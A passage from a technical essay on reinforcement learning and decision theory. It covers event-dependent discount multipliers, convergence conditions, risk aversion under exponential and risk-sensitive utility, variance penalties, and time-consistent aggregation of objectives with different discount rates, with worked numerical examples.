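Horizon continuity makes the left side go to zero. If the differences $\mathbf u^{\Omega}-\mathbf u^{\pi}$ span the whole space, $\mathbf B^n$ must go to zero too. Pitis assumes only that the utilities themselves span the space, which isn't quite enough. A counterexample has one state and one policy, with a reward of 1, a multiplier of 2 and a utility of −1. These values satisfy the recursion, and horizon continuity holds because there is no other policy to switch to, but $2^n$ grows without limit. The conclusion still holds when the agent has a rich enough set of policies for the differences to span the space.

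The check is easier if no multiplier exceeds 1. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the multiplier depend on the state, the action and the next state, but keeps it between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the sum converges as long as the policy sometimes makes a move with a multiplier below 1, because no other move can undo the reduction. The fisherman with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.9 also keeps making a move with a multiplier below 1, but the 1.2 for going out more than reverses its effect.

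White uses low multipliers to divide an endless task into parts. In one experiment, a simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, and turns carry an extra penalty, which is larger with a passenger on board. With a multiplier of 0 for the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, ignores which way it will face afterwards, and completes the trip with a total reward of −8. With a multiplier of 0.1 for the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from a better direction and gets −7.7. The result also depends on whether the multiplier is attached to an event, such as the pickup, or to a state. If the multiplier is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never delivers the passenger. It keeps driving away and coming back, because each return multiplies all later penalties by 0.

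Economists use multipliers above 1 in some models of periods when interest rates fall to zero, where households temporarily value the future more than the present. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, give a condition called eventual discounting that allows such multipliers. It requires that, for some number of steps $n$, the expected product of the next $n$ multipliers is below 1 from every starting state. The fisherman with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.7 fails for $n=1$, because the multiplier at home is 1.2, but passes for $n=2$. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. If it holds and rewards are bounded, an optimal policy exists, and it can be found by the standard method of repeatedly updating estimates of value. The estimates converge to the true values, even though a single update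 can make them worse.

In one of their examples, which resembles the walker who slips, a multiplier of 1.02 persists with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The condition is $1.02\,p<1$. The example comes from a model of government spending that uses values of $p$ up to 0.82, well within the limit.

Stachurski and Zhang assume that the agent can't influence the multipliers, as when they depend on the state of the economy. If the agent chooses between events with different multipliers, every policy needs a finite value. For this case, *Dynamic Programming* shows that it is enough for all multipliers to lie below some number $b<1$, and gives a weaker condition based on spectral radii. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) reaches a similar result by replacing the single number in the usual convergence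 proof with a nonnegative matrix whose spectral radius is below 1.

### Expected sums and typical sums

The order in which multipliers occur matters, as well as whether their average is below 1. Suppose half of all steps have a multiplier of 1.2 and half have 0.6, for an average of 0.9, and each step has a reward of 1. The agent is equally likely to start with either multiplier.

| How the multipliers arrive | Spectral radius | Expected sum |
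|---|---|---|
| They alternate | 0.849 | 6.8 |
| A coin flip decides each one | 0.9 | 10 |
| Each repeats with probability 0.9 | 1.093 | infinite |

When multipliers tend to repeat, long runs of 1.2 add more to the expected product than long runs of 0.6 take away. Stachurski and Zhang find the same effect in a model where the multiplier drifts up and down over time. In one case the multiplier averages about 0.95 but is persistent enough to make the spectral radius about 1.006, so eventual discounting fails.

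If the multipliers are independent of one another, the average multiplier determines whether the expected sum is finite, but it doesn't describe what usually happens. Suppose each step has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of either 1.5 or 0.5, chosen by a coin flip. The average multiplier is 1, so the expected weight on every later reward is 1, and the expected sum $1+1+1+\dots$ is infinite.

But the product of one multiplier of each kind is $1.5\times0.5=0.75$. In the long run about half the flips go each way, so on almost every path the weight shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.866$ per step, and the sum is finite. If the two multipliers alternated, for instance, the sum would be 10 if 1.5 came first and 6 if 0.5 came first.

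Rare paths account for the difference. After 100 steps with 50 large and 50 small multipliers, the weight is about 0.0000006. The expected weight is still 1, and more than half of it comes from paths with at least 75 large multipliers, which together have a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. An observer watching a thousand such agents would almost certainly see none of these paths and could easily conclude that the expected sum was finite.

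An agent that maximises expected utility has to include the rare paths in its calculation. Doubling the reward at every step makes almost every path better, but both expected sums are infinite, so comparing them doesn't favour the larger reward. The limit in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's definition exists on almost every path, but its expected value is infinite. The "eventually better" rule does rank the doubled reward higher, because its expected total after $n$ steps is $2n$ rather than $n$.

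Horizon continuity fails in this example, which matters when the agent has to choose when to stop. Suppose the agent gets no rewards while it waits, but can end the sequence at any step by taking a prize worth 1. Taking the prize after $n$ steps has an expected utility of exactly 1 for every $n$, while waiting forever is worth 0. If we raise the larger multiplier from 1.5 to 1.6, each extra step of waiting increases the expected utility by 5 per cent, so the agent always prefers to wait one more step and never takes the prize. The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem also never stops, but that is because it keeps changing its mind. This agent is time-consistent and never stops because it has no best plan to carry out.

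## Risk aversion as a source of event-dependent multipliers

The investor who cares only about her expected final wealth has unequal multipliers, although she doesn't mind when anything happens. Risk aversion can have the same effect. Suppose a freelancer receives a payment at each step and cares only about the total, but dislikes risk. A common model of her preferences is exponential utility,

$$u=1-e^{-(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)},$$

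where $x_i$ is the payment at step $i$. Each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so she turns down fair gambles.

### Exponential utility

An even chance of 0 or 4 is worth as much to the freelancer as a sure payment of 0.675, because $\tfrac12(1+e^{-4})=e^{-0.675}$. This sure payment is the certainty equivalent of the gamble. If she already has 10, the certainty equivalent is still 0.675. This property is known as constant absolute risk aversion, and it makes her memoryless, since past payments never change how she ranks lotteries over future ones. By the memorylessness theorem, each payment must therefore have a reward and a multiplier. If the first payment is $x$ and the rest add up to $S$, then

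$$1-e^{-(x+S)}=(1-e^{-x})+e^{-x}\,(1-e^{-S}),$$

so $r=1-e^{-x}$ and $m=e^{-x}$. A payment of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ has a reward of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5. Two such payments are worth $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$, which agrees with $1-e^{-2\ln 2}=1-\tfrac14$.

The first payment halves the value of later ones only because it makes her richer, so its multiplier of 0.5 is not a sign of impatience. A step with no payment has a multiplier of 1. A loss of $\ln 2$ has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 2, because losing money makes later payments matter more to her. If she can lose money, she violates the upper limit of 1 that Bowling and colleagues place on multipliers.

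She violates temporal indifference because of ordinary risk aversion. In the half–half test, let $e$ be a payment of $\ln 2$, let $e'$ be a step with no payment, and let the continuation be another payment of $\ln 2$. One lottery gives her an even chance of two payments or none, worth $\tfrac12(0.75+0)=0.375$. The other always gives her one payment, worth 0.5. The expected total payment is the same in both, but she prefers the second lottery, in which the two payments never occur together.

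### When the multiplier is a linear function of the reward

The freelancer's multiplier is $m=1-r$, a straight line. A similar line appears whenever a memoryless agent also ranks lotteries over the first event in the same way whatever follows. Let $F$ be the utility of the continuation. If nothing follows, the agent ranks these lotteries by the expected value of $r(e)$. If the continuation follows, it ranks them by the expected value of $r(e)+m(e)F$. When the two rankings agree, the uniqueness theorem gives

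$$r(e)+m(e)F=\alpha+\beta\,r(e)\quad\text{with }\beta>0.$$

Dividing by a nonzero $F$ and rearranging shows that $m(e)$ is a linear function of $r(e)$:

$$m(e)=A+k\,r(e),\qquad u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+A\,u(\tau)+k\,r(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* develops the underlying idea of utility independence. One part of an outcome is utility independent of another if the agent's ranking of lotteries over the first part doesn't depend on the second. Memorylessness makes the continuation utility independent of the first event, and the extra condition makes the first event utility independent of the continuation. When both hold, utility is either additive or multiplicative.

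If $k=0$, every event has the multiplier $A$, so the agent has a single discount factor and its utility is a discounted sum. If $k$ isn't 0 and $A=1$, multiplying the recursion by $k$ and adding 1 turns it into a product:

$$1+k\,u(e_1,\dots,e_n)=\big(1+k\,r(e_1)\big)\cdots\big(1+k\,r(e_n)\big).$$

The freelancer has $k=-1$. The investor, whose multiplier is always 1 more than her reward, has $k=1$ and likes her good luck to come together. If $A$ is positive but not 1, the utility of an event and its continuation is still a product, with discounting inside it:

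$$1+\tfrac kA\,u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(1+\tfrac kA\,r(e)\big)\big(1+k\,u(\tau)\big).$$

Besides the straight line, $\beta=1+kF$ must be positive for every available continuation. In the running example, the line through events $a$ and $b$ is $m=0.1+0.4r$, so this condition fails once $F$ falls to −2.5, where the agent switches from $a$ to $b$. Adding event $c$, with a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5, breaks the pattern even for good futures, because the line would require a multiplier of 1.3. If nothing follows, the agent is indifferent between $a$ and an even chance of $b$ or $c$. If a continuation worth 5 follows, it prefers $a$, by 6.5 to 4.5.

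### Discounting inside the exponential

The freelancer might also prefer to have money sooner. The obvious way to model this is to discount the payments before applying exponential utility:

$$u=1-e^{-(x_1+\gamma x_2+\gamma^2x_3+\dots)}.$$

But these preferences aren't memoryless. Let $\gamma=0.5$, and suppose she can choose between a sure payment of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. Today she takes the sure payment, since the gamble has a certainty equivalent of only 0.675. If both options come one step later, the sure payment counts as 0.5 and the gamble as an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a certainty equivalent of 0.566. She now prefers the gamble, so putting a step with no payment before both options has reversed her ranking.

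The reversal happens because discounting halves the stakes, and exponential utility makes her less cautious about small gambles than about large ones. She can still be time-consistent if she keeps discounting from the original date. When the delayed choice arrives, she then takes the gamble as planned, although she would have refused the same gamble on the first day. If she restarts the discounting at each step, she abandons the plan, even though she discounts by powers of a single factor.

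Replacing the exponential with another smooth curve doesn't help. The following short proof is an original derivation. Suppose $u=f(x_1+\gamma x_2+\dots)$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where payments can be any amount from 0 up, $f(0)=0$, and $f$ has a continuous, positive slope. If a step with no payment comes before a sequence with a discounted total of $S$, memorylessness requires

$$f(\gamma S)=m\,f(S),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \gamma f'(\gamma S)=m\,f'(S).$$

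Setting $S=0$ gives $m=\gamma$, so $f'(\gamma S)=f'(S)$ for every $S$. Applying this repeatedly gives $f'(S)=f'(\gamma^nS)$, which approaches $f'(0)$ as $n$ grows. So $f$ has the same slope everywhere, and the agent is risk neutral. Intuitively, waiting shrinks a gamble without changing how the agent ranks it, and any smooth utility function is nearly linear when the stakes are small enough. If $\gamma=1$, waiting doesn't shrink the stakes, and exponential utility is possible.

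*Once Upon a Time Preference* reaches a similar conclusion in economics. It extends the usual discounted model to allow a general attitude to risk, and finds that this eliminates pure time preference unless we drop some rationality constraints.

The freelancer can still be both risk averse and impatient if she might die before being paid. If she survives each step with probability $s$ and doesn't otherwise discount, her multiplier is $s\,e^{-x}=s(1-r)$, which is again a straight line in $r$. With $s=0.5$, the sure payment of 1 has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble 0.49. Delaying both by one step reduces these to 0.32 and 0.25, so she still prefers the sure payment. The proof doesn't rule this out because her utility is no longer a function of a discounted total.

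### What Sobel's axioms imply

Matthew Sobel proved a different result about discounting and risk neutrality in 2013. He assumed that preferences over random streams are complete, transitive, continuous and nontrivial, and that they satisfy a less familiar axiom called decomposition. These conditions imply that there are unique discount factors such that the agent's preferences between streams correspond to preferences between their present values, which are random. If the agent also maximises expected utility, she must be risk neutral. The freelancer who doesn't discount maximises expected utility without being risk neutral, so her preferences violate at least one of Sobel's axioms.

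Sobel (2024) later qualified this conclusion by showing that, under the axioms, preferences are represented by a weakly monotonic function of a linear function. The utility can be taken as linear exactly when the converse of decomposition also holds. Without the converse, an agent can discount without being risk neutral.

### Choosing policies with exponential utility

In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied how to choose policies in a Markov decision process with exponential utility over undiscounted rewards. For endless tasks, they looked for the policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. In the long run, the certainty equivalent per step is $-\ln\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the spectral radius of the matrix $\mathbf B$ from the previous section, whose entries are transition probabilities times multipliers.

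For example, suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the freelancer gets 0 or 4. Then $\lambda=\tfrac12(1+e^{-4})\approx0.509$ and the certainty equivalent is 0.675 per step, the same as for a single gamble. If each result instead repeats with probability 0.9, the average payment is still 2, but long runs of zeros make the total much riskier. As a result, $\lambda$ rises to about 0.900 and the certainty equivalent falls to 0.105 per step.

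Jaquette's 1976 paper, which Pitis lists among studies of sequential decisions without additive utility, applied exponential utility to the discounted total. Jaquette showed that with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists but may need different rules at different dates. For example, if the freelancer with $\gamma=0.5$ can choose between the sure 1 and the gamble at every step, she takes the sure payment at the first step and the gamble at every later one. She needs to know only the date, because constant absolute risk aversion makes her past earnings irrelevant.

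### One certainty equivalent at a time

Another way to combine discounting with risk aversion is to calculate a certainty equivalent at each step and then discount it. If $U'$ is the uncertain value of everything from the next step onwards, the value today is

$$U=x+\gamma\,I(U'),\qquad I(U')=-\ln\mathbb E\,[e^{-U'}].$$

Economists call these risk-sensitive preferences and associate them with 1995 work by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. A more general version includes a coefficient for the strength of risk aversion. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (2015) notes that the preferences converge to ordinary expected utility as this coefficient goes to 0.

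With $\gamma=0.5$, the delayed gamble is now worth $0.5\times0.675\approx0.34$ and the delayed sure payment is worth 0.5. The freelancer prefers the sure payment both now and later, so her preference no longer reverses. But she now cares when the coin lands. If it lands today and the money still arrives at the next step, she has an even chance of a value today of 0 or 2, which is worth 0.566. She therefore prefers the gamble to the delayed sure payment if the coin lands today, and the sure payment if it lands tomorrow.

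A lottery over sequences can't express this preference, because both versions of the gamble give the same payments with the same probabilities. Economists represent it with temporal lotteries, which include when the agent learns each result. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced them in 1978. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Temporal Resolution*, mentions uses of recursive preferences in studies of climate change, fiscal policy and repeated games.

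Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, determine which preferences over endless temporal lotteries are both recursive and monotone. Recursive preferences value the present by combining today's consumption $c$ with a certainty equivalent $I$ of the value of the future. Monotonicity requires, roughly, that the agent prefer a lottery that gives better odds of a better lifetime. After a suitable relabelling of utility, only two kinds of preference remain:

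- Constant factor: $U=u(c)+\beta\,I(U')$, where adding a constant to every possible value of $U'$ adds the same constant to $I$.
- Variable factor: $U=u(c)+b(c)\,I(U')$, where $I$ has that property and multiplying every possible value of $U'$ by a positive number also multiplies $I$ by that number.

Both $\beta$ and $b(c)$ lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof in *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) starts from monotonicity, which lets us value the same uncertainty before or after combining it with today's consumption. The two calculations must agree, which gives a system of equations that few functions satisfy.

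The exponential certainty equivalent works only with a constant factor. Adding 1 to both outcomes of the gamble between 0 and 4 raises its certainty equivalent from 0.675 to 1.675, as required, but halving both outcomes gives 0.566 instead of half of 0.675. Expected value shifts and scales with the outcomes, so it also works with a variable factor. Using the two together gives the event-dependent recursion of Uzawa and Epstein. The preferences of the freelancer who may die at each step follow this recursion, with $b(c)=s\,e^{-c}$. She is averse to risk because the multiplier varies with consumption, but she doesn't care when a coin lands if her consumption stays the same.

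In *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014), Bommier and Le Grand prove the related result that, among the preferences studied by Kreps and Porteus, only Uzawa's preferences and the risk-sensitive ones are both stationary and monotone. The 2017 theorem covers a wider class of certainty equivalents and excludes several popular models proposed by Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil. The theorem doesn't show that rationality requires monotonicity, so a defender of those models can reject that premise.

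### Variance penalties

Some agents dislike risk in a way that requires them to remember past rewards. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The table shows its four possible plans when the penalty is three times the variance.

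| Plan for the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so an agent that has just received a reward of 1 turns down another, even though it could take it without giving up any other reward. This happens whenever the penalty is more than twice the variance. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this plan. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal indifference and suggest adding the missing history to the state.

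The penalty also violates independence. The agent prefers a sure total of 2 to a sure total of 1. But if a coin flip gives it a total of 1 on tails, it prefers 1 to 2 on heads, because both outcomes then give the same total. No expected utility function can represent all its preferences, however much history the state includes.

Remembering past rewards is still enough to find the best plan, because the variance is the smallest possible average squared distance from a fixed target. We can therefore write the objective as

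$$\mathbb E[X]-3\operatorname{Var}(X)=\max_c\ \mathbb E\big[X-3(X-c)^2\big],$$

where $X$ is the total reward. Once we fix the target $c$, the agent maximises an ordinary expected utility. With $c=1$, totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1, so the agent chooses the opposite of its first reward. But the best target depends on which plans are available, so we have to search over targets as well as plans.

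### Separating time from risk

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use this approach for a broad class of attitudes to risk. A designer chooses a discount function and, separately, a function $f$ that determines a value for the uncertain discounted total $G$:

$$\max_{c_0}\ \big(-c_0+\mathbb E[f(c_0+G)]\big).$$

This is the variance penalty when $f(y)=y-3y^2$, with $-c_0$ as the target, and the exponential certainty equivalent when $f(y)=1-e^{-y}$. The discount weights can follow any schedule that starts at 1 and never rises, including a hyperbolic one.

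The agent's state includes the date and a "stock", which is the running total of past rewards in units of the next step's reward. If $\gamma=0.5$ and the agent starts with a stock of zero, a first reward of 2 gives it a stock of 4, because a reward of 4 at the next step would add the same amount to the discounted total. The algorithm works backwards from a known final step to find the best action for every date and stock, then searches a grid for the best starting stock $c_0$.

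Earlier work on stocks required that discounting all outcomes by the same factor leave their ranking unchanged. Exponential utility and variance penalties fail this requirement, as the gamble between 0 and 4 shows for exponential utility. Moghimi and colleagues avoid the requirement by judging all outcomes from the starting date. They prove that their backward method is optimal as long as the objective respects mixtures, meaning that if one set of outcome distributions is at least as good as another in every situation, it is still at least as good when chance decides which situation arises. The expected utility of the total meets this condition once the starting stock is fixed.

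In experiments on trading an American put option and landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, the method earned higher returns than an earlier approach to hyperbolic discounting that used the same rule at every date. These comparisons show that ignoring the date lowers returns when the discount function makes the date relevant, but they give no reason to prefer hyperbolic discounting itself. For endless tasks, Moghimi and colleagues use their method up to a planning horizon, then switch to a risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting, and they bound the resulting error.

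## Several objectives with different discount rates

An agent can also have several objectives and discount each at its own rate. Suppose it has two, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and ranks sequences by the average of their two utilities. Option X is worth 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, while option Y is worth 0 on the first and 1.5 on the second. With no delay, the agent prefers Y, by 0.75 to 0.5. If a step with no reward comes before both options, X is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and Y is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the agent prefers X.

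Putting the same event before both options reverses the agent's preference between them, so the agent isn't memoryless. No single multiplier fits the waiting step, because X requires 0.9 and Y requires 0.5. The average of the objectives doesn't fit this kind of discounting even with a separate multiplier for each event, although each objective alone fits a single discount factor.

### Weights that change at every step

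In general, let the agent maximise $U=w_1u_1+w_2u_2$, where each objective $i$ has its own rewards $r_i$ and discount factor $\gamma_i$. Then

$$U(e\cdot\tau)=w_1r_1(e)+w_2r_2(e)+w_1\gamma_1u_1(\tau)+w_2\gamma_2u_2(\tau).$$

When the agent plans for the time after $e$, it weights the objectives by $w_1\gamma_1$ and $w_2\gamma_2$ instead of $w_1$ and $w_2$. In the example, each step multiplies the weight of the second objective relative to the first by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. If the two objectives had the same multiplier at each event, their relative weights would stay the same and the agent would be memoryless, even if that multiplier varied between events.

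A reward that counts equally on both objectives has an average weight of $\tfrac12(0.9^k+0.5^k)$ when it is $k$ steps away. The first four weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The second is 70 per cent of the first, the fourth is 81 per cent of the third, and the ratio approaches 90 per cent. The agent is therefore more patient about distant waits than about immediate ones, like a hyperbolic discounter. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that the match can be exact. If the discount factors in a large group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is

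$$\int_0^1\gamma^k\,d\gamma=\frac1{1+k},$$

which is the rule that led to the unused gym membership.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses the same effect to model procrastination. Each day an agent either works or plays. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 on one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3 on another, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two utilities.

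| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent resets to equal weights each day, it faces the same choice each time and plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. If it instead keeps the weights from its original plan, play has weight 0.5 on the second day and work has weight 0.9. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works.

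The agent that resets its weights has a fixed ranking but violates plan agreement. Keeping the original weights satisfies plan agreement, but the ranking is then no longer fixed. A weighted sum with different discount factors can't have both properties, because it would be memoryless if it did, and it is not.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

We might hope to avoid the problem by combining the objectives in some other way. As in his earlier work, Pitis considers rankings of prospects, each consisting of a state and a policy, and proves that no overall ranking satisfies all of these premises:

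- Expected utility: the ranking on each objective satisfies the four axioms, and so does the overall ranking.
- Dynamic consistency: Pitis's version of time consistency holds on each objective and overall.
- Pareto indifference: two prospects that are equally good on every objective are equally good overall.
- Technical conditions: the method works for any set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discounting, and every objective makes some difference.

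Pareto indifference is weaker than a requirement to follow unanimous preferences. Pitis chooses the weaker condition so that an objective can have a negative weight, as a sociopath's wishes might.

The proof starts from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, given expected utility and Pareto indifference, the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant. The weights are the same in every state because the theorem covers all prospects at once.

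Now take two policies that the agent could follow after some action. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between their utilities on the two objectives just after the action. Let $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma$ be the action's multipliers on the first objective, on the second, and overall. We can calculate the overall difference before the action in two ways. Discounting on each objective and then adding gives the left side of this equation, and adding first and then discounting gives the right side:

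$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1+w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2=\gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2).$$

If the policies tie on the first objective only, then $\Delta_1=0$ and the equation gives $\gamma=\gamma_2$. If they tie on the second only, it gives $\gamma=\gamma_1$. Both kinds of pair exist when the objectives conflict. Suppose the first objective ranks three policies $\Pi$, $\Lambda$, $\Omega$ from best to worst, and the second ranks them in reverse. Some lottery between $\Pi$ and $\Omega$ ties with $\Lambda$ on the first objective, and a different lottery ties with $\Lambda$ on the second, unless the break-even odds coincide. So $\gamma$ must equal both $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, which contradicts the assumption that the objectives can have different discounting.

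The setup contains one more premise, which is that the overall ranking depends only on the current state. Pitis drops it and lets the weights depend on the history $h$. If $x$ is the action, the equation then requires only that

$$\gamma\,w_i(h\cdot x)=\gamma_i\,w_i(h)\quad\text{for each objective } i.$$

Each objective's weight shrinks by that objective's multiplier, up to a scale factor common to all the weights. The overall reward must then depend on history, even though the reward on each objective doesn't. For example, playing contributes less to the overall total on the second day than on the first.

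### Carrying the weights in the state

Pitis adds one number to the state for each objective and multiplies it by $\gamma_i/\gamma$ at each step, so the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. Here are the weights and overall rewards for the procrastinator when the overall factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
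| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.3 |

An ordinary discounted sum with a factor of 0.9 now gives the right plan, which is to play on the first day only. Its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, as before. When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only needs to know the date. If the multipliers vary with events, the agent has to keep track of their running product for each objective.

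Pitis leaves the overall factor undetermined. With $\gamma=0.5$, the weight on play would stay at 1 and the weight on work would grow by a factor of 1.8 each day, but the agent would make the same choices. We used the same freedom when we rescaled the fisherman's utilities at sea. Choosing one factor requires comparing situations with different histories, and Pitis treats how to do this as an open normative question.

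### Who decides the later weights

After ten steps in the example, the relative weight of the second objective has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its original value. If the objectives belong to two people, the impatient one might complain that her wishes now barely count.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that it can be fair for an impatient person's relative weight to shrink over time. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years. A planner who starts afresh with equal weights would then give Ada some of Bertha's savings, which Millner and Heal expect most people to find unfair to Bertha. They prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when the weights at date $t$ are proportional to $w_i\gamma_i^t$. Using these weights amounts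 to giving each sister a constant weight and counting her utility from the day of the inheritance. Ada's later weight is small because she preferred to have her share early.

This defence is weaker when the people change. Millner and Heal also imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, where citizens disagree about how much to leave for their descendants. Each generation is likely to give its own members' opinions fresh weights, because earlier generations no longer have a vote. Millner and Heal describe what they think would happen, and don't claim that it would be right.

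Conflict can arise even when people are equally patient. Miyagishima's *Time-consistent fair social choice* shows that even when everyone has the same preferences, the Pareto principle and time consistency conflict with a duty to reduce inequality regardless of the past. Miyagishima argues that people should bear some responsibility for their past choices, and proposes a form of equity that takes the past into account.

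Pitis is less willing to let the first date decide everything, and considers two compromises. One is to reset the weights every $N$ steps, which makes the procrastinator play once after every reset. The other, which he calls historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step, in shares of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. He tests historical discounting on an agent whose tastes shift over the first ten steps, until it enjoys play only after a long enough break.

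| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Utility as judged at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With $\eta=0.95$, the agent gets almost 99 per cent of the utility that its first plan offered, and its later tastes still prevail eventually. Both are possible because the first plan gives so little weight to the distant future. The overall factor $\gamma$ is no longer arbitrary, since it determines the size of the inherited weights relative to the fresh ones.

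### Which premise the economists would drop

Jackson and Yariv prove an impossibility theorem without using lotteries. The members of a group discount the future at different rates and choose one consumption stream for all of them. The group's utility function must be smooth, respect unanimous preferences, and satisfy Koopmans's conditions of stationarity and independence. Under these conditions, the group must use a single discount factor, equal to that of some member. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator.

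A compromise discount factor fails because the group would reject some changes that every member wants. Suppose one member has a factor of 0, the other has a factor of 1, and the group uses 0.5. Consumption is the same in three periods, and the members consider changing it by $+\varepsilon$, $-6\varepsilon$ and $+6\varepsilon$, in that order. If utility is linear in consumption, the first member gains $\varepsilon$, and so does the second, since $\varepsilon-6\varepsilon+6\varepsilon=\varepsilon$. But the group's utility changes by $\varepsilon-3\varepsilon+1.5\varepsilon=-0.5\varepsilon$.

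Majority voting doesn't help. With a third member whose factor is 0.5, and a second possible change of $+2\varepsilon$, $-6\varepsilon$ and $+3\varepsilon$, the majority's preferences form a cycle. The members with factors of 0 and 1 prefer the first change to no change, those with factors of 0 and 0.5 prefer the second change to the first, and those with factors of 0.5 and 1 prefer no change to the second. The published version of the paper, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), concludes that non-dictatorial voting methods in general produce intransitive decisions.

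Jackson and Yariv would keep unanimity and give up time consistency. They think a group without a dictator must either reverse its decisions or find a way to commit itself. Millner and Heal reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, and that dropping time invariance is enough to avoid the conflict with unanimity. They make the same objection to Jackson and Yariv's experiment, in which subjects chose on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones, and fewer than 2 per cent passed the test of consistency. But no subject chose a plan and later decided whether to keep to it, so the experiment tested only stationarity.

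Zuber (2011) shows in *The aggregation of preferences* that a social ranking can respect the Pareto principle, be time-consistent and ignore history only if individual utilities are additive and the social utility is a linear combination of them. For the ranking to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber considers these conditions unlikely to hold, and the article's subtitle, "can we ignore the past?", suggests that independence of history is the premise to reconsider.

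Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, keep a single rate for society and use a different Pareto condition, which they call consensus Pareto. Under this condition, equal treatment and continuity, society chooses its rate by a generalised form of median voting.

For one agent with several objectives, it seems best to let the weights change over time, as in Pitis and in Millner and Heal. This needs only one extra number per objective. A commitment device that holds the agent to its first plan would produce the same behaviour, so the device would favour the first date's weights just as much.

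### Ranked objectives

All these ways of combining objectives let a large enough gain on one make up for a loss on another. An agent that considers one objective infinitely more important than another allows no such trade, and so violates continuity. Hausner proved in 1954 that if the agent still satisfies the other three axioms, vectors can represent its preferences. We compare two vectors by their first entries, and look at the second entries only if the first are equal, and so on. So (2, 1) beats (1, 100) but loses to (2, 3). For lotteries, we compare the expected value of each entry in the same order.

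Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and obtain the familiar recursion with a matrix as the multiplier:

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),\qquad \Gamma(e)=\begin{pmatrix}m_1&0\\ c&m_2\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for two levels}.$$

The matrix is zero if $e$ is terminal, and otherwise lower triangular with positive diagonal entries. The proof is the same as for ordinary utilities, except that the uniqueness theorem allows more ways to rewrite a utility. We can add any multiple $c$ of the first entry to the second, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then both options gain the same amount. But adding a multiple of the second entry to the first could change which option is preferred.

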